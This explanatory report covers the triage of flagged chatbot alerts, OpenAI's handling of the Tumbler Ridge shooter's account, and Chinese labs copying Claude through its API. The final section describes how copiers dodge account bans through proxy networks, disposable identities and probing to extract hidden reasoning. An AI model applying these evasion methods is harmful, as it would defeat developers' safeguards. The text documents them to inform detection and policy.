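The obvious remedy is to read the worst cases first. Suppose software marks 6,000 of the 120,000 weekly alerts as urgent, including those about 90 of the 108 planners. Reviewers can read the urgent alerts in 500 hours, so they get to those 90 cases within days, even if the other alerts wait for months.

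After half a year, alerts about the other 18 planners would wait 14 weeks instead of 13, because the urgent pile always goes first. Sorting therefore helps only to the extent that software can judge severity from the flagged text before a person has looked at it. That is easy when a user describes a weapon, a school and a date in one message, but much harder when someone asks about a building's opening hours on Monday and about ammunition on Thursday.

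Many tools sort alerts by something other than severity or urgency. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, describes a Google tool that gives images a higher review priority the more likely they are to be abusive. Ranking by likelihood alone can put a near-certain case of spam ahead of a 5 per cent chance of a shooting this Friday, even though the possible shooting should be reviewed first.

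In the Observer's case, urgency may have been the easiest of these to judge. A simple program that searched for dates could have moved the teenager's file to the front if he gave the date in the flagged conversation, but if he gave it elsewhere in his account, someone would have had to open the file to learn that it was urgent.

### What false alarms do to the people who read them

Alerts can fail even without a delay, because reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms a day can stop expecting real ones. Security staff call this alert fatigue, and it has long been a problem in security operations centres, the teams that watch a company's networks for intruders.

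Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres and interviewed 21. Participants felt that the great majority of the alarms they saw were false. Checking them was tedious, and the researchers warned that it can lead to burnout and eventually desensitise analysts to alarms. The 99 per cent in the title reflects practitioners' perceptions rather than a measured rate. With so few participants, the study can't show how often tired analysts dismiss real attacks.

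For AI developers, the most useful finding from Alahmadi and colleagues is that many alarms analysts call false are technically right. The tool detected the behaviour it was built to detect, but the behaviour had a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator scanning the company's own network. The paper calls these alarms "benign triggers". A novelist's murder scene can set off a violence classifier in the same way, since the text does describe a killing. Training the classifier to recognise violent text better won't remove that alert, because the reviewer needs to know who is writing and why.

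Experiments on visual search suggest that people also miss things simply because they are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. In the invented example, fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. If reviewers also missed 30 per cent of those, they would dismiss about 32 of the 108 planners after reading their conversations. Reading text differs from searching images, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to doubt that human reviewers reliably correct a classifier's mistakes.

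### The alarms at Target

In 2013, criminals stole about 40 million customer card numbers from Target, an American retail chain, although its security software had detected the attack. *Missed Alarms and 40 Million Stolen Credit Card Numbers* (Riley, Elgin and colleagues, Bloomberg Businessweek, 2014) reconstructs the case. About six months before the theft, Target had begun installing a $1.6 million malware detection tool made by the security firm FireEye. On 30 November, the thieves installed software to send the card numbers out of Target's network, and the tool flagged it. Monitoring staff in Bangalore saw the alert and told the security team in Minneapolis, which took no effective action.

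The thieves began moving the data out on 2 December, according to *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee. Target therefore had about two days to prevent the loss. It removed most of the malware on 15 December, three days after the Justice Department told it about suspicious payment card activity.

Target acknowledged that its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up, but disputed the common description of its alerts as ignored. In both accounts somebody saw the alerts, and the tool had classed them as urgent, so neither a faster queue nor a severity label would have helped.

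The reason for the Minneapolis team's choice is less certain. Two people familiar with Target's security operations told Businessweek that staff may still have viewed the new tool with some scepticism. That would fit alert fatigue, but nobody has published how many other alerts the team was handling that weekend. The tool could also have deleted the malware automatically, but according to Businessweek, Target's team had switched that function off. Companies often do this with new security software because a false alarm could cause it to delete a program the business needs.

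### A classifier that raises fewer false alarms

Better tools can reduce the load. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier to detect child sexual abuse material in images, including AI-generated ones. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* explains that the company already used hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abusive files. Hash matching rarely flags innocent pictures, but it can't find new abusive images. For those, OpenAI used a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection non-profit.

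OpenAI estimates that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The images it flags are about twice as likely to show abuse. This is consistent with the first estimate, because if 100 flags become 52 and the number of real cases stays the same, the share of flags that are correct rises by a factor of 1.9. The figures also imply that about half or more of the old tool's flags were wrong, since all the real cases must be among the remaining 52.

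News reports differ on what OpenAI measured and how. Kumari's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* says the result came from early internal evaluations, while the Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026) says it came from testing with partners. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* describes the 48 per cent as a fall in *false* flags. Such a fall would double the precision only if nearly all the old flags had been wrong, so the figure is more naturally read as a fall in total flags. All three reports rest on OpenAI's own account.

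Newsroom America lists results from some outside companies that also tried the tool, but the results measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is the precision for those flags only. SafetyKit found that the tool detected 90 per cent of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which is the sensitivity for one type of image. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban, which depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. None of these figures would apply to a platform where abusive images are much rarer, because precision falls with the base rate.

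Until now, buyers of such tools have had little information about how well they work. In April, François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) complained in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that no one could say how well child-safety algorithms perform, and that organisations routinely give up on them because they can't evaluate them. Without error rates, a team can't work out how many reviewers it needs. The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with its classifier covers the tool's evaluation, known limitations and how to interpret its precision in live use. It also describes additional internal signals for severe subcategories, which could help teams sort cases by severity.

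If the invented company cut its 120,000 weekly alerts by the same 48 per cent, it would receive 62,400, fewer than the 80,000 its staff can read. The backlog would begin to shrink without new hires. Precision would still be below 0.2 per cent, though, so the work would be just as monotonous.

Developers may not be able to achieve the same improvement for violent plans. An abusive image is usually evidence of a crime in itself, whereas a sentence about killing someone may be fiction, anger or a plan. People still have to review what the image classifier flags, and some cases then go to the police. UA.News reports that law enforcement agencies told OpenAI during the tool's development that they lacked resources. If a developer reduces its own backlog by referring more cases, the police backlog may just grow.

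On the same day, OpenAI announced a measure that apparently doesn't depend on the queue. When ChatGPT's safeguards flag an attempt to find or make abusive material involving children, ChatGPT shows a warning, removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. The company can act at once because a mistaken pause lasts only one day. It closes accounts and reports users to the authorities only for repeated violations. For rarer dangers, automatic pauses would affect many more harmless people for each dangerous one. If the invented company paused everyone its violence classifier flagged, it would lock out about 120,000 harmless people each week to interrupt 108 planners for a day.

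## Why did OpenAI not alert police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting?

In June 2025, OpenAI's staff read violent ChatGPT conversations by Jesse Van Rootselaar, and the company decided not to tell the police. Eight months later she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Staff had read the case and argued about it, so a review backlog can't explain the decision. OpenAI says the case fell short of its threshold for referring a user to the police. The victims' families say that investigators wanted to report her and that executives overruled them.

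### From the flag to the lawsuits

Both sides agree on the main events. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned the account that month but did not refer her.

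Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from press reports. The Decoder, summarising the Wall Street Journal, writes that Van Rootselaar described gun violence scenarios over several days. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*, the magazine Mother Jones reported that OpenAI banned her for discussing an attack on a famous shopping mall. She also allegedly simulated a mall shooting on the gaming platform Roblox.

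Accounts of the staff debate come from press reports and the plaintiffs' allegations, and OpenAI has not confirmed the details. According to the Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the posts, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account thought its user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). O'Leary's letter did not mention any disagreement.

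After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning banned users missed. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. If her name was enough to find the account, OpenAI may already have had the information linking it to the first.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, injured many others and shot herself. After learning of the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

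Canadian ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. In her letter two days later, O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*.

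Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 people who were at the school during the shooting sued later. The province and the local school district have also sued. The province accuses OpenAI of negligence and of designing an unsafe product, and wants it to pay for a new school. By November, OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in a federal court in California over the shooting.

### Who made the decision?

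The plaintiffs say that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the RCMP and that the company's global affairs team overruled them. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, leads that team, which handles public relations and policy. In one complaint, quoted in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs allege that Lehane or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. They allege this "on information and belief", meaning that they believe it but do not know it first-hand. Lehane is not a defendant.

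Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to Lehane. Kwon said he oversees both the investigators and the legal department, and he denied that political or public relations factors played a part. In the statements NPR published, he did not say who made the decision or whether Altman approved it, and he did not deny that investigators had recommended a referral.

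Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's lawyers influenced the decision. Brian Fishman, the company's head of strategic risks policy, told the British public inquiry into the 2024 murder of three girls in Southport that legal experts make these judgement calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*. The Journal also described a summer 2025 meeting where staff discussed about ten cases to settle the criteria for referrals. Investigators pushed for many more referrals, while the legal team argued for more privacy, a view that Altman had reportedly expressed within the company, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*.

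Most plausibly, lawyers or executives in Kwon's part of the company turned down a recommendation from some of the investigators, at least partly on privacy grounds. If so, the plaintiffs are wrong about Lehane but right that the people who had studied the threat did not make the final decision. The public evidence does not settle this, because Kwon is defending his own departments and the Journal relied on unnamed sources.

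### Where the case stands in court

As of early December 2026, the court had not ruled on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the evidence about the conversations secret. OpenAI had argued that disclosure could harm the RCMP's investigation and that US law on stored communications and British Columbia's privacy rules also justified secrecy. Corley rejected all three arguments, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She noted that no Canadian authority had formally asked for the documents to stay sealed.

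Corley ordered that largely unredacted versions of the complaints be made public by 8 December. Instructions for making weapons and one person's name will be left out. The two sides must still negotiate over redactions to the full chat logs. The complaints should show more of what Van Rootselaar wrote, but they remain the plaintiffs' account of how OpenAI responded.

OpenAI also wants the cases moved to Canada. In September it argued that British Columbia's courts were best placed to judge questions about local policing, mental health care and gun regulation (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account was based in California, and that British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some families with very little compensation. Corley is due to hear the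 motion on 17 December (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*).

On 18 November, OpenAI asked Corley to dismiss the cases. It argues that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech covers conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games, and that neither the company nor Altman had a duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He says ChatGPT played a role like a therapist's for Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

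OpenAI has said that it would report the same user today, which is consistent with its legal argument that the law doesn't require it to. If OpenAI wins on this point, it will be free to raise its threshold for reporting users again.

### What "credible and imminent" meant

A spokeswoman told the Journal that in 2025 OpenAI required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" before it would refer a user to police. O'Leary wrote that reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". That sounds like a stricter test, because someone can be dangerous without having started to plan.

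Under either version, the threat had to be both believable and imminent. Grabo's distinction between likelihood and imminence matters here because Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after the ban. OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent, even if she was already dangerous.

Requiring a threat to be imminent before alerting police makes some sense if an investigator can keep watching the user, since more evidence may arrive before she has to decide. But when OpenAI banned the account, it gave up its best source of further evidence. Unless it found the user again, it could not learn that the threat had become imminent. A ban for planning violence is therefore a good time to decide whether the police should take over.

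O'Leary's letter described a more flexible test that no longer requires a user to have stated the target, means and timing of an attack, as long as there may still be a risk of imminent violence. OpenAI still uses the phrase "imminent and credible" in its public policy but now accepts less explicit evidence that a risk meets that standard.

O'Leary wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would refer the account if it discovered it today. This is an important concession, though people who know about the shooting can't easily judge how the conversations would have looked in June 2025. She also wrote that OpenAI had brought in experts "several months ago" to help refine its criteria, which suggests that it began relaxing them before the attack. She didn't say when the new criteria took effect, or whether OpenAI used them to review accounts it had already banned.

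### How low should the threshold be?

A developer could instead set its threshold by comparing the harm from the two mistakes it could make. Let *p* be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, C_false the harm from referring a harmless user, and C_miss the harm from failing to refer a real attacker. Suppose for now that a referral always stops the attack.

If the developer refers the user, its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false, because the referral is a mistake only if the user is harmless. If it does nothing, its expected cost is p × C_miss. It should therefore refer the user when:

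p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an attacker is 1,000 times worse than making a mistaken referral, a developer should report any user whose probability of attacking is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore report someone even if it is 99.8 per cent sure that the person is harmless. A developer that reports only users who are more likely than not to attack implicitly treats a mistaken referral as just as bad as missing an attacker.

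Many referrals would not stop an attacker, so the developer has to multiply C_miss in the threshold formula by the share of referrals that would.

| How bad a missed attacker is, compared with a mistaken referral | Threshold if every referral works | Threshold if one in ten works |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 91% |
| 10 times worse | 9% | 50% |
| 100 times worse | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 times worse | 0.1% | 1% |
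| 10,000 times worse | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The formula can produce absurd results if it treats the harm from each mistaken referral as fixed. In the invented example of a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, about 0.09 per cent of the classifier's alerts were real. A slightly better classifier would reach the 0.1 per cent threshold, and the developer would send the police well over 100,000 unread alerts a week, far more than officers could investigate. Each mistaken referral therefore does more harm as the number of referrals grows, so the developer needs to review its alerts before it refers anyone.

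### Why people disagree about the costs

A mistaken referral can seriously harm a user's privacy. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs, crimes they have suffered and thoughts they would never act on. When a company gives such a conversation to the police, officers learn things they might otherwise need a court's permission to obtain. The user may never find out, and so can't correct a misunderstanding. At a threshold of 0.1 per cent, up to 999 of every 1,000 people reported could be harmless, and their private conversations could stay in police files for years.

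The danger also depends on which police force receives the report. ChatGPT has users in many countries, including some where the police persecute government critics or gay people. Reporting a conversation about hating the president to those police could lead to an arrest even if it is harmless, so a reporting threshold that makes sense in British Columbia could be reckless there.

A police visit can itself cause harm. According to Mint, OpenAI argued that reporting too many users could distress young people and their families when officers turn up unannounced. This concern is fair, because many users flagged by a violence classifier are probably already in crisis. An armed officer may frighten someone who needs a doctor, and such encounters sometimes end in injury or death. A malicious person could also type threats in someone else's name to send police to the victim's home.

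Referrals could also have a chilling effect by making people afraid to talk openly. Someone with violent thoughts may hide them from ChatGPT or move to a model that nobody monitors. OpenAI would then lose a chance to detect the danger and to encourage the person to seek help. Stacey's comparison with psychotherapists supports both his own case and this objection, since patients often speak frankly because they expect confidentiality.

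A case from Texas shows how hard these judgements can be. According to Mint's summary of the Journal's reporting, a teenager used ChatGPT to role-play shooting his teachers and classmates, and uploaded a map of his school and photos of himself holding a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police. As far as the Journal's sources know, he has not committed any violence. The decision may have spared a troubled boy a police raid, but the absence of known violence doesn't show that it was right. Even if one in ten teenagers who did this went on to attack, the other nine cases would look like this one.

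OpenAI did report a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. It apparently distinguished between planning and fantasy. That distinction matters morally, but it's hard to apply when the fantasy includes a real school and gun.

These objections are good reasons to reject a very low threshold for unreviewed alerts, but they are weaker when several reviewers consider a case dangerous. Assuming referrals work, a threshold of 10 per cent, for example, would be justified only if a mistaken referral were one-ninth as bad as a missed attacker. A typical police visit, even a very distressing one, seems far less harmful than that. The chilling effect could still be large, because it falls on millions of people whom OpenAI never reports, but it comes mostly from having a referral policy at all, so one more referral adds little to it.

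Developers can also reduce the harm from each referral by sending the police only the relevant messages or asking for a mental health worker to attend. They can sometimes contact parents instead. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, since July 2026, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

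### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in a quarter

OpenAI typically made about 15 to 30 referrals a year, according to the Journal's sources. On 30 October 2026, the company said it had made over 200 in the third quarter. If the two figures count the same thing, the annual rate is now roughly 27 to 53 times what it was. ChatGPT's audience has not grown nearly that fast, so the rise probably reflects a lower threshold, better detection or both.

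The figures may not be comparable, though, because one comes from unnamed sources and the other from OpenAI. OpenAI gave no breakdown of the new figure and, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, no earlier figure for comparison. Head Topics reports that the 200 referrals concerned credible and imminent attack planning, but its article misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting to January, so its wording may not be reliable.

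The new figure suggests that OpenAI did change its policy, but it doesn't show whether the company is referring the right people. The 200 users could include dozens of would-be attackers or none. OpenAI has not said how many cases the police considered serious, or how many similar cases it reviewed and decided not to refer. If it made 800 referrals a year and each user had a 0.1 per cent chance of attacking, the expected number of attackers among them would be less than one.

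OpenAI already publishes regular figures on other kinds of reports. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the child-protection clearing house NCMEC in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests for data from governments. These figures show that the company can count and publish such reports, though they don't include violence referrals. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report on violence prevention in early 2027. The most useful addition would be what happened after each referral, which OpenAI can learn only if the police tell it.

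### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

The province claims that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice. Nobody can know whether that is true, but the police already had good reason to worry about Van Rootselaar. Officers had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had taken her for assessment under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting*. They had also seized guns from the home about two years before the attack, but the guns' lawful owner successfully petitioned for their return.

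This history could have made a referral more useful. An officer who looked up her name would have found that she had a record of mental health crises and lived in a house that had contained guns. Police might not have learned from their earlier visits that she was also describing mass shootings to ChatGPT, and a report of this might have justified another visit, a new assessment or a search for weapons.

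Alerting the police could also have made no difference. They had intervened before without lasting success. If Mother Jones is right, OpenAI's report would have described a fantasy or plan about a shopping mall. Officers might have interviewed her, found no immediate danger and left, and any effect of their visit might well have faded in the eight months before the shooting.

It is also unclear whether the RCMP had once seized a gun used in the shooting. In February, the RCMP said that it had never seized the main gun used at the school and did not know where it came from. An FBI agent has since contradicted this in a sworn complaint against James Bryant, an American charged with conspiring with Van Rootselaar. The complaint alleges that Van Rootselaar took guns from her family's safe and told Bryant in December 2025 that the police had once confiscated the one she planned to use, according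 to Global News' *FBI depicts Tumbler Ridge shooter’s guns, including ‘SKS’ once confiscated by RCMP*. Bryant's lawyers also say that the RCMP returned a gun that she later used in the shooting, as Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* reports. The RCMP says a publication ban prevents it from adding to its earlier statements.

If the allegations are true, police visiting in June 2025 could have removed a gun that the shooter later used. But if the RCMP's first account is right, she may have obtained the main gun later or hidden it elsewhere, so a search would have been less likely to help. None of these claims has been tested at trial.

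The FBI's account also suggests that much of the planning happened after the ban. Bryant and Van Rootselaar spoke daily in the six months before the attack and discussed possible target locations in August 2025, according to CityNews' *New details in extensive FBI account of Tumbler Ridge, B.C., mass shooting* (2026). They used Discord, a messaging platform where OpenAI can't see conversations. If police had started looking into her in June, they might have found those conversations later, but OpenAI could not have told them about a plan that didn't yet exist.

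Finding the second account might have given OpenAI another chance to alert police. The company's lawyers say that none of her 10,000-plus messages mentioned the school, and that her use fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November onwards. The province and the school district describe a record of more than 29,000 messages, and it's unclear what OpenAI's smaller count leaves out. Even if OpenAI is right that no message mentioned the school, the return of a user it had banned for violent content would have been a warning sign.

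A referral in June 2025 probably had a modest chance of preventing the attack, but under many plausible assumptions that would have been enough to justify it. If missing an attacker is 1,000 times worse than making a mistaken referral, and referrals stop only one attacker in ten, a referral is justified when the chance that the user will attack is above about 1 per cent. The plaintiffs allege that reviewers called Van Rootselaar a credible threat. If they did, they presumably thought the chance was higher than that.

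## Why did copying through the API continue after it was detected?

After catching Chinese AI companies copying Claude, Anthropic banned thousands of accounts, built new detection tools and changed its models. According to its own figures, the copying continued and may have grown. The companies were collecting Claude's answers, mostly through the API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Anthropic can't close the API because it sells Claude's answers through it.

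### How one model learns from another

In distillation, researchers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". They send the teacher a large set of questions, store its answers, and have the student predict each answer one token at a time. For each token, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this quantity:

loss = −ln(p)

Here *p* is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If training raises that probability from 10 to 90 per cent, the loss falls from 2.3 to 0.1. Over many answers, the student can learn the teacher's phrasing and also its way of working through a problem.

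Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. They can see the probability the teacher assigned to every possible next token, which gives the student much more to learn from than the text alone. A customer normally gets only the text, so the teacher's written-out reasoning is especially valuable to an outsider. The steps of a solution help the student with similar problems, while a bare answer teaches it very little.

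A copier can also use the model it copies for other parts of training. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the R1 model, had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A developer can use such grades to reward its own model for good answers.

A small student model may not have the capacity to learn everything a large teacher model can do, and training on the teacher's answers doesn't transfer its safeguards. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese labs collected. It also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects. It gives no figures for either result.

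It is uncertain how much the copiers gained. Even Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman, who favour sanctions against the companies involved, call the size of the transfer "unclear and disputed" in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. When a model is trained on another model's answers, the answers can interact unpredictably with its existing training, and it doesn't always improve. The number of exchanges therefore shows how hard a company tried to copy a model, but is weak evidence of how well it succeeded.

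### What bulk collection looks like

A single request from a copier can look like any other customer's. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar requests, spread over hundreds of accounts and aimed at one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated bursts. US security agencies recommend watching for accounts that run day and night and for new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum use, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

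Some of this traffic is easy to spot. Anthropic attributes one campaign to Alibaba, the Chinese technology group that makes the Qwen models. At its peak, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests a day, an average of about 860 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock.

Someone copying a model through the API can use many accounts to keep the traffic on each one low. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, relayed almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which is less than many office workers send in a morning. An investigator has to compare accounts to see anything wrong.

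Honest customers can also look like copiers. An insurer that processes claims overnight might send the same instructions thousands of times without a break. Some customers distil with permission, using official services from Google Cloud and OpenAI. Copiers differ from these customers in their identity and purpose, which they hide.

### From Microsoft's notice to 151 million exchanges

The earliest reported warning came from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and largest investor at the time. In autumn 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people they thought might be linked to DeepSeek taking a large amount of data through OpenAI's API, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025). Microsoft then told OpenAI, but Bloomberg, which relied on unnamed sources, didn't say when. Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI said only that it was reviewing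 "indications" that DeepSeek may have distilled its models.

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Bloomberg doesn't report any ban or other measure by OpenAI before then, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reacted slowly, reacted quickly without success, or received the notice too late.

OpenAI was still struggling with the problem a year later. In a memo of 12 February 2026, it told a US House committee that it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defences, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI also wrote that Chinese companies were using networks of unauthorised resellers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

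Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February, attributing over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In June, it told two US senators that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). In September, it raised its count for Alibaba to over 151 million and added figures for four other labs, including Zhipu (also called Z.ai) and the phone maker Xiaomi.

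| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not given; disclosed in February | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Not given; disclosed in February | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | Not given; disclosed in February | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
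| Alibaba (September report) | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |

These counts can't be added together or used to show a reliable trend, because the periods differ in length and the two for Alibaba overlap. DeepSeek's count is about 80 times higher in July than in February, but Anthropic strengthened its detection between the two disclosures and may have found traffic it would have missed before. The July count also includes requests from DeepSeek's own customers, which DeepSeek allegedly passed to Claude without telling them.

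If the figures are consistent with each other, Alibaba's copying continued after Anthropic had detected it. Anthropic puts the peak at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Even at that rate, the 41 days from 1 May to 10 June, the date of the letter to the senators, would account for at most 123 million of the 151 million exchanges, so at least 28 million must have come later.

Anthropic also claimed that Alibaba continued after a White House memo in April warned against such campaigns, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft*. If Anthropic has identified the company correctly, public accusations evidently didn't deter it.

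### Why the bans did not hold

Anthropic says Alibaba reached Claude through two main pools of accounts. The first had nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections to hide who was behind them. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

Alibaba didn't have to build such a network itself, because proxy services sell access to many customers. Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those it lost. A proxy service earns money from each request, so it has a reason to keep opening accounts whatever happens to any one lab.

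In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI write that when a developer blocks one route to a model, the companies' systems automatically switch to another. They can reach the same model through the developer's own API, a cloud provider or a service that resells many models.

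A lab can also get Claude's answers without an account. SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, allegedly bought transcripts from data vendors, who had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. Anthropic can ban an intermediary, but it can't recover transcripts already sold or answers a lab collected before a ban.

Bans do make copying more expensive, though perhaps not by much. The cost of each useful answer is roughly:

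(cost of opening an account ÷ answers collected before the ban + price per answer) ÷ share of answers worth keeping

Suppose that an account costs $10 to open and collects 1,000 answers before a ban, that each answer costs 2 cents, and that the copier can use all of them. (All these figures are invented.)

| Change by the developer | Cost per useful answer | Cost of 151 million answers |
|---|---|---|
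| None | 3 cents | $4.5 million |
| Ban accounts twice as fast | 4 cents | $6 million |
| Make half the answers useless for training | 6 cents | $9 million |
| Make an account cost $100 to open | 12 cents | $18 million |
| All three | 44 cents | $66 million |

In this example, doubling the number of bans would raise the copier's costs by only a third. The three measures work much better together, but a company as large as Alibaba could still afford $66 million if the answers saved it enough research.

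### What stronger measures cost honest customers

Anthropic has moved beyond banning individual accounts. It gives no figures for lost customers or sales, so the costs described here are inferred from how each measure works.

Anthropic's investigators now try to trace a suspicious network to the organisation behind it, so they can act against all its accounts together. This leaves the copier with fewer spare accounts, but the copier can keep collecting answers while the investigators trace the network. Banning a whole network also cuts off the owners of any stolen API keys, as well as unrelated customers, some of whom may not know that their supplier is breaking Anthropic's rules.

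The developer loses some revenue from such bans, but less than the volume of traffic suggests. It may have to refund payments made with stolen cards. The US agencies also say that copiers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams. A heavily shared subscription with a fixed monthly price may cost the developer more in computing than it brings in.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. When Anthropic sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, it can require proof of identity, and it bans accounts that don't provide it. In February, it also said it had tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers exploited most. These checks burden students and small companies that may have few documents to show, and some will choose a competitor that asks for none.

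Wildeford and Bearman propose light identity checks mainly for customers who send many requests. This would spare most customers the trouble, but it could miss a network like Moonshot's, where the average account sent fewer than six requests a day.

Claude also now shows customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for copying. This avoids the risk of banning the wrong person, but it affects every customer. A programmer who wants to know why Claude made a mistake has less information, and may prefer a rival model that shows every step. Some labs still extracted fuller reasoning. One tested more than 12,000 requests, most of which failed, and then built a larger campaign on those that had worked.

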